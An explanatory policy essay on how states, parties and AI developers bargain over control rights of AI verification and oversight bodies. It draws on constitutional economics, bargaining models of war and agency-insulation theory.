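# Negotiating AI verification and oversight bodies when control over them is expected to shift

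## What is being negotiated, and who might gain or lose control of it?

Governments and companies are drafting rules for artificial intelligence, and somebody will have to check that people keep them. Either a verification body or an oversight body could do this. A verification body checks whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does when it inspects civilian nuclear plants. An oversight body has authority to examine, approve, correct or stop what AI developers do, much as an aviation regulator can ground an unsafe aircraft. Someone has to appoint the people who run these bodies, pay them and decide where they may go, and whoever holds those powers today may not hold them in five years. States, political parties and AI developers all expect this, and it affects how they bargain. Each side's wish to be in charge may stop them from agreeing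 at all.

Several of these bargains are open at once in late 2026. Washington and Beijing agreed in September to start a dialogue on advanced AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). But in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump opposed global AI rules, while President Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, which lets them block the president's nominees and bargain over spending (Franzen, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, 2026). Over the summer, the heads of the three leading American AI companies published governance plans, which *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Tech Policy Press) treats as parts of one emerging regime.

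### What the bodies would do

Treaty proposals repeatedly call for confirming what a country does with its AI chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can find and watch more easily than code or data. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a long halt to the most advanced AI development. The draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. So that inspectors could check these limits, countries would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a monitored facility. Inspectors there would first determine whether the chips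 were running existing models or training new ones.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into two tasks. The verification body must confirm that a country's declared computing is what the country claims, and that there is no undeclared computing, either during hours missing from a known data centre's accounts or in a data centre that nobody has reported. The body can check much of the declared work with records and technical tests, but it has to send people to inspect everything else in person.

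Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. That is longer than an American presidential term, so one party may well pay for the tools and another be the first to use them. Until then, physical inspection can often stand in for technology that does not exist yet, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). A body that starts early would therefore depend heavily on human inspectors, and the power to send them would matter more than it might later.

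An oversight body's clearest task is to test a model before its developer releases it. In an example rule from Baker and colleagues, examiners measure how far a new model would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. If the risk looks unmanageable, the developer must reduce it and pass further tests before releasing the model widely. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed something similar in mid-2026. According to Tech Policy Press, his plan follows the example of the American aviation regulator and would require third parties to test every model above a set amount of computing for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

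Evaluators' findings depend on how much access they have to a model. According to *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026), developers today generally give outside evaluators only "black box" access. Evaluators can question the model and read its answers, but they cannot see its training data, algorithms or weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Two competent evaluators could therefore reach different verdicts on the same model if only one of them could look inside it.

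### The powers that make up control

Control rights are the powers that decide what a body does. This section covers seven that negotiators care about: appointment, removal, voting, budget, access, ordering inspections and amending the body's rules.

Suppose countries A and B have set up a verification body. Its council has five members, two from each country and a chair, and a director manages the inspectors. B has declared that a data centre only runs existing models for customers. A notices that the site draws far more electricity than this work should need, suspects a banned training run and asks for an inspection. B refuses, saying the building also holds military records.

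When a council splits two against two and the chair abstains, the voting rule can determine whether an inspection goes ahead. Under a green-light rule, an inspection goes ahead only if a set number of votes approves it. Under a red-light rule, it goes ahead unless a set number of votes stops it. If that number is three in both cases, the same votes block the inspection under the green-light rule and allow it under the red-light rule.

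| Control right | How it can decide the dispute |
|---|---|
| Appointment | Whoever picks the chair picks the person who can break the tie. |
| Removal | If B alone can dismiss the director, she has a reason to delay until the evidence has gone. |
| Voting | The same tied vote stops the inspection under a green-light rule and permits it under a red-light rule. |
| Budget | B pays half the body's costs. If it withholds the money, the body may have no specialists to send. |
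| Access | The inspectors get into the building but may read only the electricity meters, so they cannot tell a training run from ordinary use. |
| Ordering inspections | If only the director can open a case, A must first persuade her. If any member country can, A opens it alone. |
| Amending the rules | B finds enough votes to exempt buildings that hold military records, and A loses before anyone has examined the evidence. |

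A could hold six of these powers and still lose the dispute on the seventh. The power to amend matters especially in a long-lived body, because whoever holds it may be able to rewrite the other six. Negotiators have two common ways to plan for the future. Insulation means rules that make a body hard for later officeholders to redirect, such as fixed terms and protection from removal. A sunset clause ends a rule or a whole body on a set date unless the parties renew it. The two partly conflict, because insulation preserves today's bargain while a sunset clause reopens it, letting whoever has become stronger ask for more.

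Proposals for real bodies often give little detail on these matters. The literature review *International AI Institutions* covers forty-nine proposals for new AI institutions but lists as open questions whether such institutions should decide by consensus or simple majority and what rules should govern changes to their mandates. Scher and colleagues are more specific. They put an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members and a technical body to coordinate verification. They want few parties to have a say in amendments so that the agreement can adapt quickly, but a handful of governments could then change the rules for every other signatory.

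### Three negotiations

The first of the three negotiations is between states, which bargain over treaties and the bodies that verify them. Their bargaining power depends a good deal on who leads in AI, because an agreement without the leading countries would achieve little. The lead can change, and people disagree about its current size. Trump said in September that the United States was ahead of China by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They also acknowledge that their own treaty would give up the American lead. Accepting equal votes is a concession only while a country is ahead, because once its rival catches up, equal votes reflect their actual positions.

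Within a country, political parties bargain over the law that creates an oversight body, and an election can shift control of that body, though rarely all of it at once. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* notes that the Democrats will hold the committee chairs and the subpoena power from January 2027, while Trump keeps his veto and the enforcement agencies until January 2029. A party may therefore control an agency's budget but have no say in its daily operations.

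Developers and governments also bargain over who tests a model, how much the testers see, who pays them, and whether a bad result can stop a release. The government can pass laws, but the developer has the models and most of the people who understand them. A change in the developer's ownership or market position can upset such an arrangement. A new owner may not feel bound by its predecessor's voluntary promise. A company that is far ahead may tolerate expensive tests, or even find them useful if they slow its rivals, but it may change its mind once it has fallen behind and the tests delay its attempt to catch up.

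These negotiations depend on one another. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, expects that Washington and Beijing would each need a domestic system requiring their own companies to report serious AI incidents before the two governments could warn each other of them. A diplomat cannot credibly promise foreign inspectors access to a data centre that her own government has no legal right to enter. The parties to a domestic negotiation may therefore decide what their country can offer China without thinking much about China.

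### Wanting control, disagreeing and fearing abuse

Control-seeking means bargaining over control rights to favour one's own side, rather than over what the body should check. It is easy to suspect control-seeking in every disagreement, so it helps to consider what might explain B's refusal.

B might think the agreement sets the limit on training runs far too low, which is a disagreement over substance that a higher limit would settle. B might instead fear that inspectors will copy its military records or steal a model, in which case it should be open to stricter rules on what inspectors may see and take away. B is control-seeking if it accepts the limit and the safeguards but still blocks every inspection until it can name the chair, so that a friendly chair will send inspectors to A more often than to B.

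Fear of abuse is often reasonable. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could expose sensitive information and centralise power. One guardrail they suggest is requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Scher and colleagues accept that their own draft has parts governments could misuse, including the tracking of researchers, but they think an unrestrained race would carry a greater risk of authoritarian rule.

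Technology may remove some of this fear. Harack describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the nonprofit OpenMined and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced models. The participants inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation, so that they could trust the result without seeing each other's data. Harack thinks the underlying technology is probably adequate for commercial models, but he would not rely on it if the United States or China made a determined effort to break it. If the tools become good enough for state secrets, governments will find it harder to cite the risk of theft as a reason for refusing to agree, but they will still have to decide who appoints the chair.

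It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a party fears abuse of the body or wants control of it, since a party that wants control has every reason to talk about abuse. One rough test is which limits the party will accept. A party that fears abuse should welcome limits that bind its own appointees as tightly as the other side's, while one that seeks control will probably want discretion for its own people and limits for everyone else's. The test is far from conclusive, because sometimes a party fears a body precisely because a rival runs it, and then a seat on the council is a sensible form of protection.

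### Does anyone know which way control will move?

A shift is expected if the parties foresee, while negotiating, a change in who holds control rights or bargaining power. They may also foresee its direction, or know only that something will change.

Suppose that A and B agree that the inspectorate's chair will go to whichever of them has more AI chips in five years. If both put A's chances at 50 per cent, they must choose the rules behind a veil of uncertainty, without knowing which of them the rules will favour. Both will find protections for the side without the chair attractive, since either could be that side. If both instead put B's chances at 95 per cent, A will badly want the protections and B will see little reason to grant them. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives a similar result for great powers that consider sharing future resources.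 The joint gain from a deal is largest at even odds and shrinks towards zero as one side becomes sure to win.

Parties may still reach a deal when they know which way control will shift. A party that expects to lose office may create an independent body now to limit its losses if the other side takes power later. This is political insurance, and it works only if the body is insulated from political control. But knowing the direction of the shift can also produce a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because a party that will be stronger later cannot bind itself now not to reopen it. If B is expected to gain power, A may reject even generous terms that B offers sincerely, because A doesn't know whether B will still honor them in five years.

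The United States will have both kinds of shift. It is already known which party will take over the congressional committee chairs in January 2027, but not which party will hold the presidency when a new term begins in January 2029.

The lead in AI is a harder case, because the rivals may disagree about the odds of winning it. Trump says the United States will keep its lead, while Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Forethought's example assumes both powers agree on the odds. If each privately expects to win, both may hold out for rules that favour the leader, even if the outcome looks uncertain to an outside observer.

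## Why might uncertainty about future control make agreement easier?

When parties don't know who will control an oversight body, each has a selfish reason to prefer fair rules, because it could end up on either side of them. This "veil of uncertainty" means that an expected shift in control could help negotiators. But the argument depends on several premises, some of which fit AI bodies badly.

### From self-interest to fair rules

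The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made this argument in 1962 in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (Econlib). They separate the choice of a rule from the decisions people later make under it. A government voting on whether to inspect one data centre knows whose it is, but a government choosing how many votes every future inspection will need doesn't know how often it will be the accuser or the accused. It should expect to be each some of the time, so it has an interest in choosing the rule that works best on average.

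According to Buchanan and Tullock, such a rule has to balance the harm a member suffers when others take decisions against its wishes against the time and bargaining needed to reach a decision. The harm falls as more members have to agree, and disappears under unanimity. The time and bargaining rise steeply near unanimity, because every member can then hold out for better terms. A member unsure of its future role picks the number of votes that minimises the two combined, and it wants a higher number for decisions that could hurt it badly. On an inspection council, that might mean requiring more votes to enter a military building than to read a data centre's electricity meters.

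This argument does not require governments to be high-minded, because Buchanan relies on uncertainty that people really have. Econlib contrasts his veil with the better-known one of the philosopher John Rawls, who asked people to imagine that they did not know their place in society. Buchanan's standard example is accident law. Hardly anyone knows whether they will cause an accident or be the victim of one, so nearly everyone might agree on who should pay. Buchanan and Geoffrey Brennan returned to the idea in *The Reason of Rules* (1985). Econlib's review of the book, *Rules for Non-Radicals*, accepts that uncertainty widens the scope for agreement but leaves open whether it is enough for unanimity.

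Buchanan and Tullock list six conditions that must all hold before a self-interested party would back a rule built to favour itself. The party must be able to predict which issues will come up and, for some of them, what the fair rule would decide. It must dislike some of those results and know of another rule that would give better ones. Its gains from the other rule must outweigh its losses on everything else, and the other parties must agree to that rule. They think the first four conditions often hold, so they rely on at least one of the last two failing to keep partisan rules out.

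The need for everyone's agreement is a much stronger safeguard against unfair rules in a treaty than in domestic law. China can refuse to join a verification body whose chair is always American. By contrast, an American party that holds Congress and the presidency may be able to create an oversight body over its opponents' objections. Even in a treaty, the power to refuse an unfair rule doesn't guarantee a fair one, since the parties may fail to create a body.

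Buchanan and Tullock also admit that their analysis has little relevance where a society is split into lasting blocs and one is clearly stronger. Members of the stronger bloc know they will usually win, so on purely economic grounds they would never offer the others an equal say. The United States and China are lasting blocs, so any veil of uncertainty between them has to come from doubt about which will be stronger. American parties fit the analysis better because they take turns in office. Fitts (1990), in *Can Ignorance Be Bliss?*, argues that this turnover creates a partial veil, because legislators who hand a power to an agency cannot be sure who will run the agency later or how they will use it.

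### Making the future harder to predict

Negotiators can add to the uncertainty they already have. In *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, Vermeule (2001) identifies four main tactics that American law uses to stop decision-makers from knowing who will gain from their decisions. He also briefly discusses a fifth, random selection, which the US Constitution hardly uses. The last column of the table below applies these tactics to a verification body.

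| Tactic | American example | Possible use in a verification body |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding in advance | Legislatures cannot punish people for acts that were legal at the time. | Members agree on the grounds for an inspection before they suspect anyone. |
| Generality | Legislatures cannot pass laws that punish named people without a trial. | The rules cover every data centre above a certain size, whoever owns it. |
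| Durability | Courts generally follow their earlier rulings. | The voting rule stays the same for thirty years. |
| Delay | A change in congressional pay waits until after the next House election. | A new way of choosing the chair takes effect in five years. |
| Random selection | Courts draw jury pools by lot. | Members draw the chair's name from a list that all of them have approved. |

Constitutional theorists' most common tactic is to make rules durable, but Vermeule doubts that it works well, because people know and care more about the near future than the distant future. Suppose a biased rule is worth 10 points a year to whichever country holds the chair and −12 to the other, while a neutral rule is worth nothing to either. Country A knows it will hold the chair for the first two years. After that it has an even chance of holding the chair each year, so each later year under the biased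 rule is worth −1 to it on average. Over thirty years the biased rule leaves A 8 points worse off (20 − 28), so A should prefer the neutral one. But if A values each year at only 80 per cent of the year before, the first two years are worth 18 points and the other twenty-eight about −3. A will then support the biased rule, even though it is just as uncertain about who will hold the chair after year two.

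If the rule is delayed, it no longer covers the period A can predict. If it starts in year three, A loses its 18 points and goes back to preferring neutrality. Vermeule explains the rule on congressional pay in this way. A legislator who might lose the next election could be voting a pay rise for the rival who takes the seat. He explains the Emoluments Clause similarly. It bars members of Congress from taking a federal office if Congress created it or raised its pay during their current term. A president might promise such a job in return for a vote, but by the time the member can take it, the president may have left office or changed his mind.

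Harack, Trager and colleagues estimate that the tools for checking data centres need about five years of work. If they are right, governments that agree now on who will direct those checks are choosing for a time after the next American presidential election, whose winner they don't yet know. Even without such a delay, agreement can be easier early in an administration. In 1886 Senator Sherman noted that a bill on counting electoral votes had come up at the start of one, "when no party advantage can be derived from our decision". The same reasoning supports settling who will control an American oversight body well before the 2028 campaign has a clear favourite.

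Too much delay would be harmful in a field that changes as fast as AI. Vermeule imagines a constitution that delays every law by ten years, so that the laws in force are always written by people who knew nothing of the past decade. Negotiators could avoid most of this harm by delaying only the rule for choosing the chair and letting the technical standards take effect immediately.

Vermeule also points out that self-interest motivates people to act, so officials who cannot see what they stand to gain may do less. He thinks this helps explain why the Constitution puts more of these rules on Congress, which its framers wanted to restrain, than on the president. A government that sees no advantage for itself in a verification body may accept fair rules for it and then put little effort into building it.

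The Constitutional Convention of 1787 gives some idea of how people behave when they write rules meant to last. George Mason told his fellow delegates that their descendants would be scattered through the lowest classes of society within a few years, so they should protect those classes. Gouverneur Morris said that nobody could know which state he or his children would live in the next year. According to Vermeule, delegates from large and small states still often pursued their short-term interests and settled the major questions partly by frank bargaining. He cites Robert McGuire, who found that votes at the convention correlated with the economic interests of the delegates' constituents and, more weakly, with those of the delegates themselves. This is evidence that uncertainty about the future did little to restrain self-interest, though the correlations don't show how the same delegates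 would have voted on rules they expected to replace in a year. The delegates still reached an agreement, so a weak restraint combined with hard bargaining may be enough.

### What shared control is worth

A party should prefer shared control to a contest for it when

u(share) > p·u(win) + (1 − p)·u(lose)

Here p is the party's chance of winning control if there is no deal, and the utility u measures how much the party values each result.

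Forethought illustrates this with a numerical example about the United States and China. Without a deal, one of them gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to take nearly all future resources. The winner ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1, while a deal gives each of them 5,000. Forethought assumes that both countries value every tenfold increase equally, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Utility is then the base-10 logarithm of the number of units, which gives 4 for the winner, 0 for the loser and about 3.7 for each side under the deal.

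At even odds, the contest has an expected utility of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2. A guaranteed 100 units would have the same utility, since 10² = 100, so 100 units is the contest's certainty equivalent. Under the deal, each side would get fifty times that amount. Each needs only 100 units to be as well off as in the contest, which leaves 9,800 to bargain over.

By the same method, both countries prefer an equal split to the contest as long as the United States' chance of winning, p, is between about 0.08 and 0.92. The contest is worth 4p to the United States and 5,000 units are worth about 3.7, so it will accept the split if p is no more than about 0.92. China's chance of winning is 1 − p, so it will accept if p is at least about 0.08.

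| Chance that the US wins | Least the US will accept | Least China will accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 0.90 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Some deal is possible in every row, but in the last two it cannot be an equal one.

Forethought also argues that both sides should want to settle early, even if one of them is already ahead. Suppose the American chance is 0.80, which leaves about 8,400 units to bargain over. A year later it might be 0.99 or 0.61, with equal probability, leaving either 879 or about 9,700 units, an average of about 5,300. The average is lower because the amount rises less when the odds move towards even than it falls when they move away. Forethought finds that the weaker side benefits most from settling early, while the stronger side has some reason to wait. The weaker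 side can still persuade the stronger side to settle by offering it a larger share of today's gain.

### How much depends on the assumptions

These results depend on an assumed utility curve and very high stakes. If both sides valued each additional unit equally, the contest would be worth 5,000.5 units to each at even odds, and an even split would leave both half a unit worse off. Uncertainty would then give them no reason to share. If only one side valued units this way, a deal would still be possible, but that side would demand a little over half, while its more cautious rival would accept as little as 100 units. Uncertainty can therefore lead to an unfair agreement, because the side that fears losing more will accept a smaller share to avoid the risk.

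Control of a verification body is also usually worth less than control of nearly all future resources. If utility is still logarithmic, but the side that controls the body gets 6,000 units and the other side gets 4,000, a contest at even odds is worth about 4,900 units to each. Sharing control equally would give each side 5,000, a gain of only about 100. Both sides would accept an even split only if each side's odds of winning were between roughly 0.45 and 0.55. At 0.60, the favourite wants at least 51 per cent, which would be easy to arrange with money but is hard to arrange with a single chair. Protecting the losing side therefore reduces the harm of losing control, but it also narrows the range of odds at which both sides would agree to share control equally.

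Everything so far assumes that the two sides agree on each side's chance of winning. If each puts its own chance at 0.95, each demands at least 6,310 of Forethought's 10,000 units, and no division can satisfy both. With stakes this high, only extreme overconfidence prevents a deal. Two sides that each put their own chance at 0.80 would still accept as little as 1,585 units apiece. When the stakes are lower, much less overconfidence can prevent a deal. In the 6,000 and 4,000 example, agreement becomes impossible once both put their own chances above about 0.55.

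Negotiators could easily be that overconfident. Vermeule cites the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, who observed that people's judgments of what is fair lean towards their own interests. Judgments about who will win may well lean the same way. American and Chinese officials have good reasons to talk up their chances in public whatever they think in private, so outsiders can learn little from their speeches about the value of p that each government would use.

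The last assumption is that the parties will keep their word. At even odds in Forethought's example, a doubtful promise can still be worth having if a breach only returns both sides to the contest they would have had anyway, so Forethought says that parties can tolerate some chance that a deal fails. A country needs more confidence if keeping the deal while the other side cheats would leave it behind and certain to end up with 1 unit. At even odds, it should then sign only if it thinks the chance of the other side complying is above about 54 per cent (2 ÷ 3.7). If it started with an 80 per cent chance of winning, the threshold would be about 87 per cent.

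A verification body can reduce this risk by catching a breach while the honest side still has time to respond. Forethought suggests that the two powers could grow at the same pace, each retaliating if the other moves ahead too quickly. This would work only if each can see what the other is doing, no single breach is decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation. Forethought worries that a country might build the decisive technology in secret, but the commitment problem would remain even if nothing were hidden.

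### Locking in mistakes

Early agreements are made while people know little, which Forethought considers the main objection to its own proposal. People may later regret an agreement because they reasoned poorly even given what they knew at the time, and not only because a sensible bet went against them. Perhaps they gave up something without understanding its value. Forethought's example is Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little money, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

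A government could make a similar mistake with a verification body. For example, it might accept a permanent exemption for small data centres and learn five years later that these centres can train dangerous models. If those who benefit from the exemption can block amendments, the mistake will be very hard to correct.

Forethought replies that some deals are only possible while the outcome is uncertain, so waiting for more knowledge means giving them up. It would rather limit the damage from bad deals by having the parties cap how much of their future resources they commit, or agree to cancel the deal if an adjudicator later finds that one of them seriously misjudged its terms. They could also make a shorter deal and renegotiate near its end. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after thirty years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources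 would prove, and Forethought thinks this may have made the treaty possible. It concedes that none of these safeguards is fully reliable and that they would also block some good deals.

The reply is persuasive for technical rules, which negotiators can review on a fixed schedule without renegotiating who is in charge. It is weaker for control rights. A shorter deal or a sunset clause encourages the stronger side to ask for more, and Forethought warns that both sides may race for a better position as the end date approaches. A clause that lets an adjudicator cancel the deal has a similar weakness, because the parties must first agree on who appoints the adjudicator.

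## Why might an expected shift in power make agreement harder?

The veil of uncertainty helps negotiators agree if they cannot tell whom a rule will favour and expect each other to keep it. But often they know whom it will favour, or they doubt that a rival will keep its word once it becomes stronger. Either problem can prevent a deal that would leave both sides better off.

### Holding out for a lasting advantage

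*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) divides cooperation between states into two stages. The states first bargain over which agreement to adopt, and then each tries to stop the other from cheating. Earlier theorists, who concentrated on cheating, argued that states cooperate more easily if they care a lot about the future, because a cheat then has more to lose from retaliation. Fearon accepts this but shows that caring about the future can also make the bargaining harder.

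Suppose countries A and B both want a verification body, but each wants to name its permanent chair. Both would rather accept the other's chair than have no body. Fearon models this kind of dispute as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out, hoping the other will give in. Both lose something each year without an agreement, but the one that holds out longer gets its preferred chair for as long as the agreement lasts. If the better deal is worth x a year to A and the worse one y, winning is worth (x − y)/r to A, where r is the rate at which A discounts the future. When A cares more about the future, r falls and winning is worth more. Waiting also hurts A less, because an agreement next year is worth nearly as much as one today.

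Fearon measures the deals on a scale where the two sides' yearly shares add up to 1. If neither side gives in at once, the average wait is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

where c₁ and c₂ are what each side loses in a year without an agreement. In his example, the winner gets 1 a year and the loser 0, while each loses 5 in every year of delay. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, the average wait is one year. Halving the rate doubles the wait to two years. If the rate stays at 10 per cent but a year of delay costs each side only 1, the wait rises to five years. Governments that see no hurry about verification should therefore argue longest about who runs it.

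States also settle sooner if the gains from cooperation will end on a known date, because whichever state gets its preferred terms has less time to benefit from them. A sunset clause should therefore make it easier to agree on a chair. But a state has less reason to keep to the agreement when it has little future cooperation to lose.

This is consistent with the argument that parties choose fairer rules when the rules will last, because that argument applies when they don't know who will gain. A rule that whichever country has more AI chips picks the chair could favour either country over thirty years, so making it durable makes it harder to predict who will gain. But if the rule is that A always picks the chair, everyone knows who gains, and making it durable only increases how much each side stands to gain or lose.

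Fearon's assumption that only two deals are possible is a serious limitation. He concedes that bargaining theory gives no clear answer when the parties can offer compromises. If each side knows how much delay would hurt the other, they usually settle at once. If they don't know, a side that can tolerate delay may still hold out to show that it can. Countries negotiating over a verification body have a lot to trade, since one could take the chair while the other gets more say over the budget or the power to order inspections. A long quarrel over the chair would suggest that at least one side is testing how long the other will hold out, or that the chair matters more than everything else on offer.

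### Promises that a stronger side won't keep

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) lists commitment problems among the reasons states fight wars that leave both of them worse off. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces the main kinds of commitment problem to the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power.

Powell argues that because fighting is wasteful, there is always some agreement both sides would prefer to it, even if they are fighting over something they cannot divide, such as the chair of an oversight body. Suppose a contest would give country A the chair with a probability of 60 per cent. Both countries would do better to draw lots at the same odds. According to Powell, the real obstacle is that the loser may refuse to accept the result.

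In Powell's model, two sides divide a pie worth 1 every year. They value each year's pie at δ times the previous year's, so the whole stream of pies is worth B = 1/(1 − δ), or 10 if δ is 0.9. Each side has a guarantee, M, the least it can secure without the other's cooperation. In Powell's main example, a side secures M by going to war. A country that leads in AI might instead refuse a treaty and try to make its lead permanent.

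Suppose the rising side's guarantee is 3 now and the declining side's is 6, so a deal must give the declining side at least 6. The rising side can hand over this year's entire pie, which is worth 1, and promise a share of later pies. But nobody will believe a promise that leaves it with less than its guarantee next year. If that guarantee will be 9, it can credibly promise only 1 of the 10 that the pies from next year onwards will be worth, and that 1 is worth 0.9 today. Its best offer is 1.9, so the declining side will act while it can still get 6. If the guarantee will rise only to 4 and stay there, the rising side can credibly promise 6 from next year onwards, which is worth 5.4 today. Its best offer is then 6.4, and a deal can hold.

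Powell's general condition follows from the same reasoning. With the rising side as side 1 and the declining side as side 2, bargaining breaks down when

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left-hand side measures how far power shifts in one period. The right-hand side is the surplus, meaning what the two parties would have left to share after each received its guarantee.

| Rising side's guarantee next year | Shift in power | Surplus | Best credible offer to the declining side | Result |
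|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9 × 9 − 3 = 5.1 | 10 − 9 = 1 | 1.9 | The deal fails |
| 4 | 0.9 × 4 − 3 = 0.6 | 10 − 9 = 1 | 6.4 | A deal can hold |

A shift that meets this condition always causes a breakdown, but a deal can also fail when the condition isn't met. Suppose the rising side's guarantee rises by 1 a year, from 3 to 9, while the declining side's falls from 6 to 0. No single year's shift is larger than the surplus. But even if the declining side got the whole pie for six years and everything above the rising side's guarantee after that, that would be worth only about 5.2 today, less than the 6 it can secure now. If the same rise took ten years, the rising side could credibly promise about 6.5, and a deal would be possible.

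The less a contest destroys, the smaller the shift in power that can prevent agreement. In Powell's war example, if fighting would destroy a tenth of what is at stake, a sudden shift of just over 11 percentage points in the rising side's chance of winning is enough to make a patient rival fight. Governments that see an AI race as only slightly wasteful would therefore struggle to agree even if they expected only a modest change in the lead.

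In Powell's model, both sides already know everything, so inspectors could not solve the problem. A member that has grown stronger can demand new terms openly. Better information can also make agreement harder. Powell's example is Britain in the 1930s, which became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted.

A concession can also cause the feared shift in power. Powell applies the same reasoning to territory such as the Golan Heights, which affects how strong each side will be in later bargaining. Control rights could work the same way. If A lets B appoint the director, B may learn more about A's data centres and be better placed to demand the next concession.

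This mechanism may not operate often between states. The clearest evidence in *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) comes from legislatures, where one election can turn a minority into a majority. Powell had earlier suggested that differences in economic growth shift military power too slowly to cause wars in this way. The lead in AI could change faster than an economy grows, but nobody knows how much bargaining power would shift with it. Monteiro and Debs (2018) object in *An Economic Theory of War* that, under Fearon and Powell's theory, a rising state should keep the peace while it grows stronger, yet Germany and Japan were weak, rising states that went to war in the Second World War. The theory therefore explains refusals by a declining side better than refusals by a rising one.

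### Protecting an agency from the next government

The political scientist Terry Moe argued in 1989 and 1990 that election winners insulate the agencies they create because the next government will inherit those agencies and could wreck them. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (De Figueiredo, 2001) summarises the methods Moe described. The winners write detailed laws that leave officials little discretion, hire professionals who will defend their own independence, limit political supervision and give the courts a larger role. These protections last longest where new laws are hard to pass, as in the United States. In a parliamentary system, a new majority can easily repeal them.

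Insulation makes an agency less effective because the rules that stop opponents from redirecting it also prevent supporters from improving it. Opponents can weaken it further if the winners need their votes. In one of Moe's examples, American labour groups had to let business shape parts of the new workplace safety system, and these concessions crippled the Occupational Safety and Health Administration.

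Supporters and opponents of an AI oversight body could both demand rules that make it less effective. Supporters might write particular safety tests into law so that opponents who later gained control could not relax them. Opponents might accept the law only if developers could appeal several times before the body stopped a release. Each demand would make sense for the side making it, but the body would be slow to act and would have to keep using old tests on new models.

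De Figueiredo agrees that politicians insulate agencies but questions when they do it. In his model, one of two groups holds power each year, and each group's odds of holding it are fixed. A group's payoff for the year is 1 if only its own programme is running, 0 if only its rival's is, and β if both are. The group in power can overturn its rival's programme or leave it alone so that the rival will do the same later.

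The stronger group has less reason for restraint, since its rival will rarely be in office to retaliate. With δ at 0.9, both groups will show restraint if β is at least 0.55 when they are equally likely to govern each year, but β has to be at least 0.91 when one group governs nine years in ten. The threshold is lowest, at about 0.53, when the groups are certain to alternate each year. De Figueiredo explains that under alternation, a group that breaks the bargain knows it will be punished the following year, whereas under random turns it might escape punishment for several years. The prospect of soon being out of office therefore matters more than uncertainty itself. Two countries could show more restraint if the chair of an oversight body rotates between them every year than if they draw lots for it every year.

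He then allows each group to insulate its programme when it first takes office. An insulated programme survives no matter who governs, but it loses part of its value. Suppose it keeps 70 per cent of its value, β is 0.6, and both groups care equally about every year.

| Share of years in power | Average yearly payoff without insulation | Average yearly payoff with insulation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.10 (the rival overturns the programme) | 0.45 |
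| 50 per cent | 0.60 (both groups show restraint) | 0.56 |
| 90 per cent | 0.90 (the group overturns its rival's programme) | 0.67 |

Each row assumes that the rival does not insulate. The weak group gains most from insulation, because otherwise its programme runs only in the rare years when it governs. The strong group expects to be back in office soon, so insulating would damage its own programme for little benefit. De Figueiredo therefore predicts that electorally weak groups will insulate policy when they hold power. If insulation damages a programme very little, both groups will use it, and if it does too much damage, neither will. The closer the groups' odds of holding power, the more likely they are to make the same choice.

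Moe linked insulation to political uncertainty, while de Figueiredo expects one-sided insulation when there is little uncertainty and one group is likely to lose. Part of their disagreement is over what "uncertainty" means. De Figueiredo treats uncertainty as highest when the odds are even, and he acknowledges that his results would support Moe if uncertainty meant a high chance of losing power.

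De Figueiredo finds some support for his model in American tariffs. Between 1871 and 1931, Republicans controlled both chambers in eighteen of the thirty Congresses, and Democrats in only five. Seven of the eight major tariff laws from 1890 to 1934 moved tariffs in the direction the governing party preferred, so the parties showed little restraint. In 1934 the Democrats, who had usually been the weaker party, gave the president control over tariffs, which made their cuts harder to reverse. De Figueiredo offers this history as an illustration, and it cannot show what evenly matched parties would have done. His later research, as Powell reports it, provides a better test. It found that fiscal conservatives in American states were significantly more likely to propose a line-item veto, which lets a governor strike out individual spending items, when they were politically weak.

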